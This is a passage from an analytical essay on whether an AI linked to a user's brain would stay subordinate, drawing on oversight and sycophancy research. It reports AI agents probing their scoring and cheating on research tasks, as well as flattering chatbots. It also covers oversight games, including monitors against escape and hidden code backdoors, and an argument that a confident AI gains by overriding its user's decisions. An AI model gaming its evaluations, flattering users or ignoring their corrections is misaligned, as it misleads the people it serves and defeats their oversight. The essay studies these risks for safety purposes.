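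AI systems already exploit the signals that people use to train and test them. Kwa and his co-authors cite an AI that learned to get a high score in a racing game without finishing the course. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to find out how they were being scored. Those agents weren't attached to a person, so the incident can't show how an AI would treat a signal from its user's brain. But it shows that capable agents may put a lot of effort into the scoring itself, which is a bad sign for any plan that uses the user's satisfaction as the score.

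### Could it simply want to serve?

A defender of Musk's argument can reply with Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, that in principle almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could therefore have serving people as its only goal, and it would be as reluctant to lose that goal as one of Hinton's AI mothers would be to lose her concern for her child. niplav's argument, which depends on the AI having other goals, wouldn't apply to it.

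If intelligence and goals are independent, greater intelligence doesn't have to lead to rebellion, but it doesn't make an AI more likely to serve people either. Someone still has to give it the right goal.

An AI could also want to serve people without accepting correction from them. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues analyzed an AI that wanted exactly what its user wanted but was unsure what that was. It could act on a plan at once or first give the user a chance to switch it off. The AI had a reason to leave the choice to the user, who might know something it didn't.

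That reason weakens as the AI learns more. Suppose a plan will either help the user by 10 points or harm them by 10, and the user misjudges such plans one time in 20. If the AI is 60 percent sure the plan is good, acting alone is worth 2 points on average, while letting the user decide is worth 5.5. If it is 99 percent sure, acting alone is worth 9.8 and letting the user decide is worth 9.4. An AI whose only goal is to benefit the user would then do better by ignoring the user's decision.

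An AI that knew its user well enough could therefore stop being subordinate without changing its goal. The user might be better off if the AI's confidence was justified, but would have no way to correct the mistake if it wasn't. Designers could instead make the AI value being corrected for its own sake, but Byrnes doubted that this motive would survive as the system learned more.

The drives continue to influence the cortex because they keep reacting to what happens. Even when the cortex correctly predicts that an injection will do a person good, the needle still hurts, and that pain affects the next prediction. An AI that already had a good model of its user's reactions might not need to wait for the real ones.

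### What weak supervisors can teach strong models

The other main reply is that a weaker overseer can still do a lot with good methods. Researchers can't yet test how well people would supervise a superintelligence, so they have tested weak AI models as supervisors of stronger ones.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on a task using correct answers. That model then labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and the team trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured the result as follows:

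performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student is the strong model trained on the weaker teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the same model's score when trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. With a teacher comparable to GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the team also trained it to be confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher. But students usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. This task is the most like the third layer's job because it involves learning what people want.

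Burns and his co-authors suggest that the teacher doesn't have to add any knowledge, because the strong model already has most of it and only has to learn what to do with it. Reward does something similar for a cortex that has learned about the world by itself. The experiments are good evidence that a crude teacher can direct a better-informed student, which supports the weak reading of Musk's argument.

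These results are much weaker evidence that the student would remain subordinate. The strong models had no reason or opportunity to resist their teachers. Burns and his co-authors also point out that their models had learned from text written by people, so the abilities the teachers drew out were already common in that text. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. A superhuman model would probably also know more about human errors, so it could more easily learn to say what its supervisor would say.

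Newer methods have greatly improved the results. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to judge from a weak model's internal activity which of its answers were probably right. In one comparison on general-knowledge questions, the weak model scored 43.1 percent and a stronger model scored 73.8 percent before training. The stronger model scored 74.7 percent after training on a random selection of the weak model's answers, 80.9 percent after training on the answers the network picked, and 81.2 percent after training on correct answers.

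The filter needed training on questions with known answers. It worked on new questions of the same type but did worse on other types of task, such as chess puzzles after training on multiple-choice questions. People overseeing a superintelligence might have such answers only for easy problems, not for the kind they most needed to check.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported giving the problem to nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent a week on existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap between two small models. After five more days and about $18,000, the AI agents had recovered 97 percent. Their best method also recovered 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on coding. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's usual training system.

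This supports the idea that people can use AI to improve their oversight, but the agents also tried to cheat. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak teacher and had the strong model always choose that answer. On a coding task, another ran the code to get the answers it was supposed to predict. Anthropic caught both and disqualified the results. It could do so because its staff still understood what the agents were doing, and it warned that this might not last.

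Other work suggests that a weak teacher's influence has limits that better methods may not remove. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived that the student improves at first and then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's bias. Burns and his co-authors found that when the gap between the models was large, the student's performance often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to copy the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually wiped out the student's advantage.

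This is a problem for Musk's emphasis on bandwidth. An implant that reported its user's reactions all day for years would produce an enormous number of labels. If the AI learned from all of them, it might reproduce the quirks of the signal instead of working out what the person needed. Engineers could limit or filter what it learned from, but they would then be relying on something other than a fast link.

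### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Weak-to-strong training assumes a cooperative student. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead studied games in which a weaker AI, the guard, tries to keep a stronger one from misbehaving undetected. They measured each model's general ability with an Elo rating, the system used in chess, based on people's votes in an online comparison of chatbots. In chess, a player 400 points ahead can expect to win about ten games out of eleven.

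| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success with a 400-point gap | Who gained more from greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% | The villagers |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7%, where guessing gives 50% | The judge |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector finds a fault that a programmer has hidden | 10.0% | The programmer |
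| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | The monitor |

The estimates come from lines that the team fitted to games between many pairs of models, and they fall further as the gap widens. Although a guard that is far behind usually loses, the last column gives some grounds for hope, because in three of the four games greater ability helped the guard more than its opponent. Stronger debaters, for instance, were no better at fooling the judge. Designers could look for forms of oversight that favor the guard in this way and avoid those that resemble Backdoor Code.

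The games are simple, and the team told the models to be deceptive, so the percentages aren't forecasts for real systems. In Wargames, the models only described how they would escape. The programmers' hidden faults were often obvious to people. Stronger programmers succeeded more often mainly because their faults worked, not because the faults were better hidden.

Engels and his co-authors also calculated whether people could oversee a much more capable AI by working up to it in small steps. A trusted AI would check a slightly stronger one, which people could then trust to check the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each step.

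Suppose the rules favor neither side, and a guard whose ability is 400 points below its opponent's wins 9 percent of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises the guard's chance at each step to 24 percent, but its chance of winning both is only 6 percent. Smaller steps therefore don't improve a form of oversight that gives the guard no built-in advantage, but they help if the rules favor the guard. With a 400-point advantage built into the rules, the guard succeeds 50 percent of the time with one large step and 58 percent with two smaller ones.

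The risk also accumulates with each new generation of AI. If each round of oversight had a 1 percent chance of failing permanently, the chance that people had lost control would be more than 50 percent after 69 rounds. Musk's argument has to hold for as long as people keep improving the third layer, whereas the human cortex has changed little since our species appeared.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known research on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of AI systems that do research.

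An implant would add little to most of these methods. The overseeing AI would check the third layer's plans in a data center, too fast for any user to follow, and a faster link to the user's brain wouldn't help it find a hidden fault. If the arrangement worked, the third layer would be subordinate to the overseeing AI, and the user would depend on whoever had chosen and trained that AI.

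## Whether serving drives would mean serving people

Even if engineers solved all these problems and the third layer reliably served its user's drives throughout the user's life, people might still regret building it. Satisfying a drive can leave someone without what they want or what is good for them.

### One cigarette, three targets

Take a smoker who craves a cigarette at ten in the evening. She has wanted to quit for a year and would be healthier if she did. An AI that serves her could aim at any of three things:

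- Her present urge is to smoke. An AI serving the urge would order a pack.
- Her endorsed preference, which is what she wants after thinking it over, is to quit. An AI serving that would suggest a walk or a nicotine patch.
- Her welfare is how well her life goes for her. An AI serving her welfare would presumably also help her quit.

Her endorsed preference could differ from her welfare if she had weighed the risks and decided that she would rather smoke and accept a shorter life. An AI that served her endorsed preference would then order the pack, while one that served her welfare might try to talk her out of it. Whether it should do so depends on what welfare is, which philosophers dispute. Some identify it with pleasure, some with getting what one would want if well informed, and some with a list of goods such as health and friendship. On the second view, an AI that served her welfare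 should also order the pack, provided she had made no mistake about the risks.

In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires to do things, such as smoke, from desires about those desires, such as wishing not to crave cigarettes. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but who doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt was therefore most interested in which desire a person wants to be moved by. A smoker who wants to be moved by her desire to quit, but gives in to her craving, can reasonably say that it moved her against her will. Frankfurt called someone who doesn't care which of their desires moves them a "wanton", and thought that animals and very young children were like this.

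Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and asked why it should represent the person when the craving doesn't. He thought people's judgments about what is good represent them better. The smoker both wants to quit and thinks quitting is better, so on either account the AI should help her quit.

Musk's argument starts from urges such as hunger and anger, but he told Joe Rogan that he hopes for a future that reflects "the sum of human will", which is closer to what people endorse. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he said that robots should do Neuralink's surgery so that enough people could have it for "a large number of humans" to determine the future. In Frankfurt's vocabulary, though, a person's will is whichever desire actually moves them, so the smoker's will at ten o'clock may well be to smoke. Musk presumably wants more than people getting whatever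 they find hardest to refuse.

The strong reading of his argument also assumes that the cortex would never use the AI against the drives. The smoker would be better off if this were false, because the cortex could then use the AI to help resist the craving for cigarettes.

### A platform that sees only clicks

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) worked out mathematically what happens when a well-meaning system infers what people want from their behavior. They compare the system to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

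In their model, an online platform wants its users to be as well off as possible but can see only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at one item after another:

1. With probability p, an item grips the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding to.
2. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.
3. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self until it has had enough. After each item, there is a probability q that it still wants more.
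4. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

The reflective self benefits from 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. So for each visit:

average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

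If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user stays away. In the table, v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More gripping | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Still more gripping | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As gripping as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

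Suppose a platform kept making its content more gripping for as long as visits got longer. It would stop at the fourth row, where the user gets no benefit. If it went any further, one of its most devoted users would abruptly quit. The platform can't tell the fourth row from the fifth, because the user views ten items in both.

Gripping content can be good for the user. If the more gripping items are also more valuable, so that v is 2 + 0.8p, the user's benefit peaks at 6, when p is 0.5. But the benefit is still zero for the longest visits.

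An implant might detect much more than clicks reveal. But if it mainly detected cravings, the AI would learn more about the impulsive self without learning more about the reflective one. This problem would remain even if the signal contained no errors for a powerful search to exploit, because the AI would still need some sign that the reflective self wanted to stop, and an accurate reading of cravings wouldn't provide it.

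Kleinberg and his co-authors treat what a user wants on reflection as the user's real interests. Their model therefore can't distinguish the preferences a user endorses from the user's welfare, though it can be used to show how serving urges fails both.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Twitter, which Musk bought in October 2022, is a real example. Its algorithm ranked posts by predicting how users would react, such as whether they would reply to a post or linger on it. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the algorithm's choices with what 806 users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each user, they mixed the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown with the ten latest from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

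Overall, users preferred the algorithm's tweets only slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the other set, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers angrier. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. The extra time was therefore a poor guide to what users said they valued, especially for political tweets.

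Milli and colleagues also tried ranking each user's 20 or so tweets by what the user had said about them. The resulting list was less angry and hostile, but mainly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. If people are better off hearing from those they disagree with, the preferences they endorse may differ here from what is good for them. The result is tentative because the team had so few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform with more to choose from might find civil posts from opponents that users would be glad to read.

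### Flattering chatbots

People say they want AI to be truthful, and in an international survey cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), they mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. To test how people respond to an AI that puts accuracy first, Naveed and Fain gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from accuracy above agreement to outright flattery. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version and 8.7 percent for the most flattering one.

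In two further studies, 200 people discussed political questions with one of the versions, and 198 got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions, so people who preferred a gentler assistant don't seem to have ended up with worse emails.

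Flattery matters more when someone asks for advice about a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side or didn't. The people it sided with rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers more highly and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

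The other chatbot in that experiment disapproved of what people had done, so some of the difference may come from its criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoided this problem by including a neutral chatbot. Their longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group had none. People who talked to the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than those who talked to the neutral one. But their general emotional well-being was no higher, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people as before.

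In a separate study, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their preference may have been more than an urge, since they had compared the alternatives. But they had exchanged only a few messages with each chatbot and couldn't know how three weeks of flattery might affect them.

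In the quarrel experiment, flattery changed what people thought on reflection. Someone who would have apologized may, after being flattered, calmly endorse not apologizing. So an AI that aimed to satisfy endorsed preferences could succeed by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy, and the user might never object.

### Approval and regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in ordinary use. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, to find those that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. The team defined values as principles that guide a person across many situations, which comes close to what a person endorses on reflection.

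Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. When the team included moderate cases of all three kinds, the rate was about 8 percent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent for those about software development.

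Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say they regretted it. The team reports the phrase "it wasn't me". Frankfurt's unwilling addict could say much the same after taking the drug. These users had asked for the message and chosen to send it, but afterward they didn't recognize the act as their own.

The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users more often than average approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values, which the team often detected from expressions of regret. But it was above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. An AI can therefore learn about some of its mistakes from users' regret, but not about those the users never discover.

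These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The signal used in training also seems less biased than raw approval. On 360 invented conversations designed to elicit such behavior from Claude, an Anthropic model that scores answers for training neither encouraged nor discouraged it much.

### Drives that would help the smoker quit

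The drives include more than appetites that can get in the way of what people want. Chen and Macosko count compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives. A sense of fairness may have innate roots too. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys often refused a piece of cucumber after seeing another monkey get a grape for the same task. Other researchers have suggested that the monkeys were simply disappointed not to get the grape.

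The smoker's wish to quit may itself come from a fear of illness or from love for her children. If Byrnes is right that considered goals grow out of innate drives, an AI could serve her drives by helping her quit. This is the best reply on Musk's behalf, and it removes the apparent conflict between his conclusion and what she wants.

However, it leaves the AI to decide how much each drive should count. At ten o'clock the craving may be her strongest feeling, although over the year she cares far more about her children. An AI that followed whichever drive was strongest at each moment would buy the cigarettes.

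Serving social drives isn't always safe either. Chen and Macosko list the desire for social approval among the drives that modern products exploit, and give social media as an example. A flattering chatbot probably appeals to the same desire.

People can settle some of these conflicts by telling a system in advance what they want it to favor. In 2022 Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported an experiment with about 2,000 smartphone users, some of whom got a tool that let them set their own daily limits in advance and needed no AI. Over 12 weeks, those with the tool spent 22 minutes (16 percent) less a day on social media and other tempting apps.

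A trial in Madrid is closer to the smoker's case. Eduardo Olano-Espinosa and colleagues (2022) assigned 513 smokers who wanted to quit either to a chatbot much simpler than today's AI or to the usual help from a doctor or nurse. Six months later, breath tests confirmed that 26.0 percent of the chatbot group had stopped smoking, compared with 18.8 percent of the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that a machine can help people act on a preference they endorse against a strong urge.

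Everyone in that trial had already said they wanted to quit, so the chatbot never had to work out which desire to serve. An AI that stayed with someone all day would have a harder job. A smoker might tell it in the morning to refuse any request for cigarettes, then at ten in the evening tell it to ignore that and order some. If it always obeyed her latest instruction, the morning one would be useless, but if it always obeyed the earlier one, she could never change her mind, even for a good reason. It could instead accept the evening order but wait until morning to place it, which would give the craving time to pass and still leave the decision to her.
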